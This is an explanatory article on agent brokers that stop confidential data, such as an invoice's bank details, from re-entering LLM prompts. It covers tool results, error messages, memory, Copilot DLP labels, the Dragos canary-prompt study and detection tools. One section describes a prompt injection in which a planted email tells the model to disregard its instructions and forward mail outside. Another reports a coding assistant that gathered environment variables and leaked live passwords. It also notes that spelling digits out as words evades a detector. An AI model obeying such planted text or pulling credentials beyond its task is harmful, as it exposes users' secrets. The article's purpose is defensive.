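# Preventing confidential data from being echoed back into model prompts in LLM agent brokers

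## What is an agent broker, and how does confidential data get back into a prompt?

An agent broker is trusted software that sits between a large language model and the tools or data it uses. The model only produces text. When that text includes a request to open a file or send an email, the broker carries out the request and controls how much of the result goes back to the model. Researchers also call this software a gateway, a monitor or an execution environment, and some divide its work among several components.

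Agents created the need for brokers. An agent is a system that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools until a task is complete. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that a company running a chatbot could enforce privacy at one place, the final answer. An agent reads mailboxes, databases and files, and handles their contents over many steps before it answers. By default, whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next prompt, which is all the text sent to the model in one call, including earlier messages and tool results. Re-entry happens when confidential content that the broker holds or has fetched is added to the prompt for a later model call. This content may be a document, personal data or a credential such as a password.

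An assistant in a company's accounts department might need to get a $4,200 invoice approved. The invoice holds a vendor name, an amount, a due date, a bank account number and a private note. The approver needs the vendor name, amount and due date, the payment service needs the account number, and nobody in this task needs the note. (This extends an example in Ma and Schmid's *SecureClaw* (2026), where an agent reads an invoice for the same sum and sends it to an approver. The account number, note and payment service are additions.) An agent can forward a document without having the bank details in its prompt, so how much of the invoice the model has to see is a separate question from what each recipient needs.

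### The agent loop

A language model keeps no state between calls, so the application around it has to supply the past each time. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the usual loop, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same one for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. For the invoice it runs like this:

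1. The application sends the model a prompt with the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request to get the invoice approved.
2. The model returns a structured request to call a tool, for example one that reads the invoice.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application appends the model's request and the tool's output to the history.
5. The application sends the whole history as a new prompt, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool request.

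*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to a short rule. The paper's basic agent appends the newest message, *m*, to the history, *h*, to form *h′ = h ▷ m*. If *m* is a user message or a tool result, the agent sends all of *h′* to the model. The rule sets no condition on the content of *m*, so a bank account number is sent in the same way as a weather forecast.

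Some APIs offer a partial exception to this resending. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers always send the full history, but it also describes a beta feature, message threads, in which the provider keeps the conversation and the application sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI has a comparable option, but Codex doesn't use it, partly to support customers who want OpenAI to retain no data. These features change where the history is stored between calls but don't remove anything from it.

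Data appended to the prompt once therefore goes out with every later model call in the task. If a task takes twenty model calls and the invoice comes back after the third, the account number goes out in each of the remaining seventeen. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the model provider (the company that runs the model and receives every prompt) can reuse computation from the previous call. Changing an earlier message breaks the match, so Codex appends a new message where it can, even when its own permissions change. An engineer who removes a bank account number from the history loses that reuse, and by then the provider has already received the number at least once. Withholding the number before it is first appended avoids both problems.

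### The broker's place and its two decisions

A broker is possible because there is a gap between steps 2 and 3. In Anthropic's words, the model "never runs anything on its own", and Costa and colleagues likewise leave it to the application to execute or refuse a requested call. A broker takes over steps 3 and 4, so it decides whether an action may be carried out and what the model may see of the result.

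Some brokers check only whether an action is allowed. Dantuluri and Sundi built one, described in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026). Both work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Every tool call passes through their broker with a token that defines what the agent may do. The broker checks that the token is genuine, still valid and held by the agent it belongs to, and that the call is within the token's limits. This takes about 2.6 microseconds and uses no model. In 2,000 randomized scenarios, an agent under an attacker's control could reach 1.5 actions on average. An ordinary shared credential would have allowed all 8,100. These checks greatly limit what an agent can do, but the broker doesn't check what a permitted call returns. The assistant is allowed to read the invoice, so a broker of this design would let the call through, and all five items would end up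 in the prompt.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) also works on the outgoing side. It intercepts each tool call after the model has filled in the arguments and before the tool runs, and rewrites the call to expose less personal data to the tool's operator. It does not check the tool's reply.

Ma and Schmid treat the two decisions as "related but not interchangeable", and their system assigns them to different components. When the agent reads the invoice, a gateway stores the raw document. The model gets a short summary and a reference ID, a meaningless name that replaces the stored value in the prompt. When the agent later proposes to send the invoice to the approver, a policy engine allows or denies that exact request. If the request is allowed, an executor, the only component with access to the email service, fetches the real document and sends it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) uses "broker"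 for a program that does a similar job with passwords and keys. The agent states what it wants done, and only the broker handles the credential.

Common practice covers both decisions, but loosely. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends, but does not require, that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and validate tool results before passing them to the model. The only validation of results that the specification spells out is a comparison with a schema, which describes the fields a result should have and their types. An account number in the account-number field passes that test. Tools can also optionally mark content as meant for the user, the model or both.

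A broker controls only the traffic that passes through it. For web search, web fetching and code execution, Anthropic can run the tool on its own servers and feed the output to the model before the customer's application receives anything, so a broker on the customer's side can do little more than leave these tools switched off. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers the built-in command-line tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Ma and Schmid list full coverage of sensitive reads and external actions among the assumptions behind their guarantees, and it may well be the hardest to meet in an existing deployment.

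### The routes of re-entry

Tool results are the obvious route. They include database rows, file contents and passages from a document search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes how the system appends these to the model's context to ground its answers. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that returns structured data should also return it as plain text for compatibility with older software. If a broker removes an account number from the structured field but not from the text copy, the number can still reach the prompt.

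Error messages are deliberately returned to the model in the same way. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows developers how to return a failed tool's error text so that the model can explain the failure or try again. MCP distinguishes tool execution errors, which applications should pass to the model, from protocol errors. An accepted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, moved errors about bad input into the first group so that the model can correct its input without human help. This makes agents more reliable, but it can also expose confidential data, because an error about a bad value tends to quote the value. For example, if the broker inserts a real account number into a payment request and the payment service returns an error that quotes the full number and says it has one digit too many, the model receives the account number.

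A broker also cannot assume that protocol errors will stay out of the prompt. The Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*, describes them as errors the model never sees, but the specification permits applications to pass them to the model. Even an error that contains no confidential values can be revealing. Lahjouji and Colaco note that error messages can expose the names of a database's tables and columns, and therefore what an organization records about people.

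Successful replies can also repeat the request. A payment service may confirm a $4,200 payment and include the account number that the broker supplied. Web services can repeat credentials in the same way, so Jin and colleagues' broker removes them from a service's response before the agent receives it.

Memory can return content to a prompt after a longer time. In the system that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, the host program or the agent writes entries to a store, and a search step later selects a few to insert into the next prompt. The search selects entries for their relevance to the current query, which doesn't establish that the current task permits their use. If the assistant saved a vendor's bank details in March, an employee's question about the same vendor in April could bring them back. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that the data can also appear for a different user.

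A model can accept only so much text in one call, so when a conversation's history grows too large, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a plain-language summary, which a broker could have searched for an account number. According to Bolin, the current version returns an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. A broker on the customer's side cannot read this item, so it cannot check whether the account number or the private note survived compaction.

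The last route is through messages between agents. When one agent hands part of a task to another, its message becomes part of the second agent's prompt. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of leak, reports a case in which a scheduling agent's final answer contained no confidential data, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. In CrewAI, one of the frameworks the paper examined, messages between agents include the full context of the task. In MetaGPT, another of the frameworks, every agent in the workflow can see every role's messages.

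El Yagoubi and colleagues count seven channels. Tool results, messages between agents and shared memory feed prompts directly. The other four (final answers, tool arguments, logs and saved files) carry data out, but some of that data can return to a prompt. For example, when a user continues a conversation, Codex adds its previous answer to the new prompt. An agent can also open a file that it saved earlier.

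### Attack and accident

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data the model will read, so that the model follows them. This works because the application joins the user's request and outside data, such as a stranger's email, into one prompt. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the model to send a manager a summary of recent emails about a project. One of those emails tells the model to disregard its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. A model that complies does so with the user's own permissions. In the invoice case, the private note would be a natural place to hide such instructions, since whoever issues the invoice can write anything there. Re-entry matters because the planted text has no effect until it reaches the prompt, and because the attacker's instructions can use any confidential values already there.

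Most of the routes above need no attacker. Half of the 1,000 scenarios in *AgentLeak* contain none, and El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the leaks in that half to faulty configuration, default framework behavior and overly helpful models. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model working only with trusted data can misread the user's intention or make a needless tool call, with consequences similar to those of an attack. Re-entry can happen even when every component works as its developers intended, because the plain loop puts the private note into the prompt the first time the assistant opens the invoice.

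Researchers differ on whether that moment already counts as a leak. Costa and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers cannot observe what passes between the application and the model, so harm begins when a tool call carries data out. El Yagoubi and colleagues class data in a model's context as "internal exposure", which is necessary for useful work but creates risk, and they reserve "leakage" for unauthorized movement across a trust boundary. Ma and Schmid are the strictest. They plan for an agent that an attacker fully controls, so the data is fully exposed as soon as the agent receives the raw value. Much of the disagreement is about who can read or steer the agent once the prompt exists. A company that trusts its model provider with bank details may reasonably accept the account number in a prompt. The private note is harder to justify under any of these views, because no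 step of the task needs it.

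## Why is it not enough to check what the agent sends out?

An output check inspects an agent's final answer, or the email or payment it is about to send, and blocks anything the recipient should not have. In the invoice case, such a check could stop the assistant from emailing the vendor's bank account number to the approver. But by then the model has already received the number in its prompt, where anyone with access to the prompts can read it. How much this matters depends on who the company wants to keep the number from.

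There are three possible answers:

- the model provider, with any reseller that forwards the prompt and any log that keeps a copy
- other agents on the task, and the memory they share
- the recipients of the agent's later actions, who may include an attacker

An output check only helps prevent the agent's later actions from sending the number to unwanted recipients. A provider or a second agent receives the number as input, before there is any output to inspect.

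### Is the model provider an outsider?

Some designs, including the one by Costa and colleagues, trust the model provider, so they treat a prompt as internal, like a query to the company's own database. The broker can then show the model the whole invoice. Only when the model proposes an action does the broker have to determine whether the model's output may contain the account number or the private note.

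Other designs count the prompt itself as a disclosure. GAAP, an execution environment for agents, treats the model provider as a recipient that needs the user's permission. Ma and Schmid adopt a similar practice because an attacker may control the agent. In both cases, the broker has to decide whether to share the data before the model call, so it can't base that decision on what the model does with the data.

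Whether the broker trusts the model provider changes what counts as a failure. Suppose the assistant reads the invoice and sends the approver only the vendor name, amount and due date. Nothing has leaked if the provider is trustworthy, but if a prompt counts as a disclosure, an outside company now has the account number and the private note. A broker that trusts the provider must keep track of everything the model has seen, while one that doesn't must get useful work out of a model that sees less.

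Governments also restrict what their own staff may enter into AI models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes guidelines from Taiwan's Executive Yuan that bar its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. They allow an exception for closed models on the government's own premises, depending on how secret the data is. Hong Kong tells its officials to keep classified and personal data out of external AI platforms.

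Companies that send confidential data to an outside provider often rely on a privacy setting. With Zero Data Retention (ZDR), the provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them, but the customer normally cannot check whether it complies.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, and his team checked from outside by planting fake secrets in about two million prompts and waiting for someone to use them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

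Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt carried its own web links and credentials, including working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that logged every use. Because each secret existed in only one prompt, its use meant that somebody had read that prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos could trace each use to the prompt, model, privacy setting and router, a service such as OpenRouter that accepts requests and passes them to the companies that run the models.

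The team also mapped where prompts went. Every request included an image link to a Dragos server, so a system that fetched the image revealed its address. Slightly broken requests made each router wrap the error message from the system behind it, which exposed the chain. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

The most serious leaks were break-ins at three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest to mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some with a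 ZDR flag. Customers' real requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well, according to Dragos (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026).

In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. These requests produced no answer or tool call, so even a perfect output check would have had nothing to inspect.

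Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers collected prompts by turning on request logging. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A router had been forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. A Chinese AI lab's systems also fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those with a zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection" flag. They even fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

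A fetched link is weaker evidence than a used key. The anoni.net community reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's findings by explaining that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax found no sign, in the requests it checked, that anything else had reached third parties. That explanation may well be true for MiniMax, but it may not apply to Dragos's finding, which doesn't name the lab. It also wouldn't explain how someone could post a link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, after which six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters to the provider, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

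These numbers describe particular incidents and don't give the chance that an average prompt leaks. The method also undercounts, since someone who reads a prompt but doesn't use the secrets triggers no alarm. Dragos infers from the rejected requests that the thief was at the provider's point of entry, which KBY Technologies rightly treats as an interpretation. The worst findings concern hosting companies and resellers. Dragos says buying directly from the service provider carries the least exposure, though it recorded large American providers returning to planted links too.

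OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) soon provided outside confirmation. It reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos names its three providers, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the same.

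Several providers have published incidents of their own, with quite different causes:

- Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns customer prompts from June and July. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, explains that an AI coding agent had published an access token by mistake, and that someone used it to download stored prompt samples and search them for credentials.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that lacked the full security configuration and could read requests during processing, also according to Cornelißen.
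- At Novita, a routing fault sent some requests on to another company.
- In NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the company acknowledges that on November 8 an intruder could have observed requests on one server, even those in its confidential mode.
- An incident at Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion's AI product, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports.

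Trusting "the provider" often means trusting several companies, including some the customer has never heard of, and a privacy flag binds only the company that receives the request. This doesn't show that any particular provider is unsafe, but a broker that withholds the vendor's account number keeps it out of every company's copy of the request.

### How secrets get into prompts by accident

Moore's team planted its keys on purpose, but agents also put real keys into prompts without anybody intending it. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. During one routine code review, an assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected the computer's environment variables instead, including live passwords.

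The case appears to come from NordLayer, a security vendor with an interest in such stories. Part of the evidence is the assistant's admission, which is not a reliable record of what a model did. But the mechanism is ordinary. A configuration file keeps harmless settings next to passwords, and a tool that reads files returns the whole file, so an assistant that needs one setting also gets the passwords. A check on the finished code review comes too late to prevent that.

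### What passes between agents

The other audience that output checks miss is inside the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues' AgentLeak benchmark measures what agents pass to one another. Each of its scenarios, from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, has a vault of sensitive fields and a list of those the task really requires. A scheduling agent, for example, needs a patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. If *V* is the vault and *A* the allowed part of it, a run leaks when some field *v* in *V* but outside *A* appears in a channel *C* such that

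*sim(v, content(C)) > τ*

Here *sim* measures similarity of meaning and *τ* is the threshold for a match, so a reworded diagnosis still counts. The detection software searches for planted strings, extracts structured fields and uses a language model as a judge.

El Yagoubi and colleagues class two of the seven channels, inter-agent messages and shared memory, as internal and the other five as external. The benchmark can record all seven, but the large-scale results cover only final answers, inter-agent messages and shared memory. Those results come from 4,979 runs with five 2024-generation models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the multi-agent runs, a coordinator handed work to other agents.

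| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three channels, several agents | 68.9% |

The multi-agent systems leaked less in their final answers, so an auditor who read only those would have preferred them and missed many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, but this figure is evidently the difference between the 68.9% of runs that leaked anywhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the final answer, which makes it a share of all runs. Among the runs that leaked, about 60% had a clean final answer. The table also suggests checking messages, because almost every run that leaked did so through them.

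The rate for messages depends heavily on what the benchmark counts as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that they judge each channel against the fields allowed in it, yet their table of definitions classes all vault data as unauthorized for internal sharing. Under the table's definition, even a patient's name that the second agent needs could count as a leak. The 68.8% rate is therefore better read as a measure of unnecessary sharing than of harm, and newer models may share more or less. El Yagoubi and colleagues also acknowledge that final answers are the only fair basis for comparing one agent with several, since a single agent has no other agents to message. Ma and Schmid use the same benchmark to test SecureClaw.

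Unnecessary sharing still has consequences when the second agent differs from the first, for example by running at another provider, serving other users or having tools the first lacks. If the accounts assistant asks a calendar agent to find a free half hour for the approver and attaches the whole invoice, the bank details reach an agent that is allowed to write to a calendar the entire office can read. Common safeguards don't catch this. Commercial filters that remove personal data work at the system's edge, and El Yagoubi and colleagues report that agents often ignore written privacy instructions when they coordinate.

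### When an output check is enough

An output check is the natural way to keep confidential data from the recipients of the agent's later actions, and there is a decent case for using nothing else. It doesn't require storing withheld values or putting them back. It can also be very fast, as in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, where checks take microseconds.

The stronger argument is that a fully informed model makes better decisions. In the invoice task, the seemingly unnecessary private note might warn that half the goods arrived damaged. A model that has read the note can hold up the approval, while one that has seen only the vendor name, amount and due date will probably let the invoice through. A broker could look for such warnings only if someone had anticipated them. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, current defenses likewise could not preserve both task completion and privacy on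 the internal channels.

An output check has to recognize confidential data that the model may have rewritten. For example, an attacker who can steer the model can ask it to spell out the digits of an account number as words. The model can't do this if the broker never gave it the number. AgentLeak's detector needs a similarity measure and a second language model to catch reworded data, and a live check of that quality would take more computation than a simpler one.

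An output check is therefore enough when everyone who can read the prompt, and every agent and memory that receives the data, is allowed to have it, and the outputs are simple enough to check exactly. An accounts department could meet these conditions with a model on its own machine, one agent, no lasting memory and an approval form with three fixed fields. According to the anoni.net community, the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for running models locally costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running models locally makes sense only for the most sensitive work. A department that uses an outside model can still rely on output checks for data it is willing to let the provider hold.

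The argument for a fully informed model doesn't extend to passwords and keys. A model might need to read a note, as in the damaged goods example, but it gains nothing from reading the characters of a password.

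## How does a broker know that content is confidential?

To withhold the vendor's bank account number, a broker has to know that the number is confidential. It can learn this from a label that an owner or administrator attached to the invoice, from the place or tool the invoice came from, or by searching the text with patterns or a model.

None of these works perfectly for the invoice. A "Confidential" label covers the whole file, so a broker that follows it also withholds the vendor name and the amount, and the assistant can't get anything approved. A rule that everything in the accounts folder is confidential has the same problem, and it stops working once someone copies the invoice to another folder. A search for account numbers finds the account number but probably misses the private note, because a sentence about damaged goods doesn't look confidential.

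### Where labels come from

A label records a person's judgment, so the author of a merger plan can mark it confidential even if it contains no name or number that a program would look for.

The weakness of labels is that somebody has to attach them. Companies reduce this work with defaults. Since 2022, administrators of SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, have been able to set a default label for a document library, so that a file gets its label from its location. Files already in the library stayed unlabeled unless someone edited them. A new policy labels these older files too, but each organization can have only one such policy, and it can process only ten sites (Redmond, 2026, *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*).

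Files written by AI need labels as well. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the highest label among their sources.

### Labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, finds emails and files relevant to a user's question and gives them to a model, so Microsoft's software acts as the broker. Companies can use two features to keep confidential items from reaching the model. A sensitivity label marks a file or email as, for example, Confidential or Highly Confidential. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule determines what happens to items with a given label.

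A label often does nothing to Copilot without such a rule. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that rollouts fail when a file's label reads Highly Confidential but no rule for Copilot refers to that label. Microsoft's documentation describes how the two work together:

1. An administrator creates a DLP policy for Copilot and chooses the labels to exclude.
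2. A user asks a question. Copilot works with that user's permissions, so it can only return items the user may open.
3. If an item has an excluded label, Copilot doesn't access its content or use it in the answer.
4. Copilot may still list the item among its sources.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) includes a test with a labeled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. The user still learns that the item exists, and a file name alone can reveal sensitive information.

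Microsoft first offered the rule for Copilot Chat and later extended it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where Copilot's functions switch off while a file with an excluded label is open. The rule also covers Microsoft's prebuilt agents. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026) lists Cowork, another Microsoft AI tool, among the November additions.

For a long time the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, because the service behind Copilot looked up a file's label by its cloud address. Files on a laptop have no such address, so the rule did not apply to them even if they were labeled Confidential. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes a change that has the Office app supply the label instead. Microsoft (2026) expected to complete that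 change by the end of June.

Other gaps remain in the documentation of the rule and in Microsoft's security guidance for Copilot:

- The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before January 1, 2025.
- DLP can't scan files that a user uploads directly into a prompt.
- Items don't inherit the label of the site or team they belong to.
- Copilot doesn't recognize labels on Teams chats or on data that connectors bring in from other services.
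- Administrators can't use a DLP rule to stop Channel Agent, an assistant in Teams, from summarizing labeled files.
- If someone labels a file while it is open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, the rule takes effect only when the file is next opened.

Microsoft says a changed policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports that some new rules took much longer in tests.

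Some labels also have settings that work without a DLP rule. If a label encrypts a file and denies a reader the right to copy its text, Copilot won't summarize the file for that reader. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that another setting now blocks every feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that analyzes a file's content. According to Bertram, that setting doesn't apply to Teams or Copilot Chat.

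### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled Confidential despite a DLP rule against it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and, in a February 3 advisory, attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

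Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10. A spokesperson later told Windows Report that it was a configuration update for enterprise customers worldwide (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). Microsoft didn't explain the error further at the time, and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that it hadn't confirmed how many customers were affected.

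The customers had labeled the emails and set up the rule, but the software failed to apply it before passing the emails on. Local files had a similar problem, but that limit was a known part of the design. A company can look for such failures by putting a labeled test item in every place the assistant can search. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes Sent Items as an easy place to test and questions how Microsoft missed it.

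Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because Copilot works with the user's permissions, but it would be just as true if the DLP rule had never worked for any email. The rule controls what Copilot may process, not what users may read. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, notes that Copilot's behavior departed from that design, and Microsoft concedes this in its statement.

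The reply also omits any mention of other people's messages and of what happened to the text after it entered a prompt, such as whether summaries stayed in saved conversations. Microsoft describes the emails as written by the user, but an email reply often quotes the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could reach whole threads, including incoming mail.

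Ordinary encryption would have been a poor backup in these two folders, because whoever encrypts an email always keeps the right to copy its text, so Copilot can return it to that person. The practical harm may have been small, since Microsoft already hosts these customers' email. But a company that had configured certain emails to be kept away from AI altogether didn't get that protection.

### Judging data by where it came from

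If a rule classifies content by its origin, nobody has to label individual items and the broker doesn't have to read them. Microsoft offers such a rule for email from outside the company. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and never inspects the body. Copilot then leaves external emails out of its answers and doesn't cite them. The main purpose is to keep out planted instructions, but a broker could protect confidential data in the same way. Asböck (2026) reports in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the restriction is off by default.

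Content can also be treated as confidential because of the site it comes from. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends a SharePoint feature called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides entire sites from Copilot. A site-level rule is simple to check, but it also hides the site's harmless files.

A broker can be more precise when a tool returns named fields. In the invoice case, it could withhold the account-number field and pass on the vendor name, amount and due date. This handles a mixed document better than a label on the whole file, but a rule about the account-number field misses an account number that the vendor types into the note. Copilot's email rule probably has a similar weakness. When a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the sender is internal, so the rule would presumably let it through.

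### Searching the text with BodhiPromptShield

Detection can find an account number in an unlabeled file or in the wrong field. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) presents a layer that searches text for sensitive passages and replaces them with placeholders before the text reaches the model.

The main test compared ten approaches, including no protection, on the same inputs. One set consisted of 300 documents from AI4Privacy, a collection of texts with personal data already marked. A simple scripted agent turned them into search queries, memory entries and tool calls. The other set was 493 records of agents at work from the benchmark PrivacyLens. The main measure was the privacy exposure rate:

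*PER = (sensitive passages still readable) / (all sensitive passages)*

Ma and colleagues also measured how much harmless text survived, since a detector that deletes everything would score a perfect zero on exposure.

| Detection method | AI4Privacy: exposed | AI4Privacy: harmless text kept | PrivacyLens: exposed | PrivacyLens: harmless text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 67.4% | 98% | 11.8% | 99% |
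| Microsoft Presidio | 52.2% | 97% | 8.9% | 93% |
| Casper-style | 46.7% | 95% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 22.1% | 94% | 60.3% | 93% |
| BodhiPromptShield, learned detector | 7.4% | 80% | 1.8% | 75% |

The Presidio toolkit combines pattern matching with name detection. The Casper-style method does much the same but inserts plausible false values, following an earlier browser extension. The learned detector is a small model that classifies each word by its form and context.

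The learned detector has a large lead on AI4Privacy, probably in part because its training data came from the same collection. On PrivacyLens, where most sensitive items are email addresses and names in regular formats, the Casper-style method did about as well and deleted much less of the harmless text. A company can't assume a detector will do as well on its own documents. In another test, a version trained only on clinical notes left 75.4% of the sensitive passages in general text exposed.

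Lowering the detector's threshold, the confidence it needs before it hides a passage, did not help it catch more in tests by Ma and colleagues. On a separate set of 256 prompts, they tried seven thresholds from 0.30 to 0.80, and every one left 12.5% exposed. The detector gave most words either a very low or a high score, so moving the threshold had little effect.

Sensitive text is even harder to detect in scanned documents. On 100 scanned receipts, BodhiPromptShield left 38.2% of the sensitive text exposed and kept only 55% of the harmless text. An accounts department that receives paper invoices would have to expect some sensitive text to be missed and some harmless text to be removed.

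#### Disguised and reworded data

Ma and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising passages that the learned detector had already caught. Six got less than 1% of the passages through. Swapping upper and lower case got 18.4% through, and spelling out digits as words ("four, zero, one, two" for 4012) got 28.2% through.

Passages that are confidential only because of their context, such as a reference to an unannounced project, were the hardest category even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues give only a ranking here, because the figures behind it predate the current version of their test.

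Removing a name or number doesn't always remove the sensitive fact. In a check of 102 texts, a person judged whether a reader could still learn a particular sensitive fact from each one. The fact was still there in all the unprotected texts, 52.9% of those treated with Presidio, 35.3% of those treated with the learned detector, and 23.5% of those treated with a cruder detector that uses fixed rules. These rates are rough because there were only 17 texts per method. The fixed-rule detector also deleted 40% of the harmless text in the PrivacyLens test.

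Models were poor at the same judgment. The main model labeled the fact as learnable by a reader in 81.4% of cases, against 57.8% for the person, and their labels matched barely more often than chance. A larger model did better but fell short of the agreement between two people. All the models were open-weight, with at most about 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. Still, a broker shouldn't rely on a model to catch paraphrases until someone has compared its answers with people's.

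In a separate attack, a model received the protected text and four possible values for a detail the learned detector had removed. It picked the right value 64.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A real attacker usually has no such shortlist, so the figure overstates the everyday risk, but the surrounding text clearly reveals a lot about what was removed.

Detection does help with exact names and numbers. In 200 agent tasks, the learned detector cut the share of identifiers that reached the agent's final action from 13.7% to 3.1%. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 2.42 to 2.21 on a scale of 0 to 3. With a larger agent model it fell from 2.46 to 1.40, which suggests that the loss of helpfulness depends heavily on the model.

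### What to do with unlabeled data

Labels, origin and detection can all fail to identify an item as confidential, so a broker needs a default for items that none of them flags. It can include these items in prompts or withhold them.

Copilot's label rule lets unlabeled files through because, as Bertram explains, it works by matching labels. Microsoft's list of supported conditions doesn't include a missing label, so an administrator can't simply tell Copilot to exclude everything unlabeled. This default lets people use the assistant before anyone has sorted through years of old files, but a confidential file that someone forgot to label can end up in a prompt without anyone being warned.

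Microsoft plans to narrow this gap. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control that would keep unlabeled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if they have already been classified as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that it will release the control in January 2027. Sensitive items that the classification misses would presumably still appear in answers.

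A broker that withholds unlabeled data avoids these silent leaks but blocks a lot of ordinary work. The accounts assistant couldn't read an invoice from a new vendor until someone labeled it. Employees under time pressure might label everything as harmless, or upload the invoice into the prompt themselves, which in Copilot bypasses the DLP scan.

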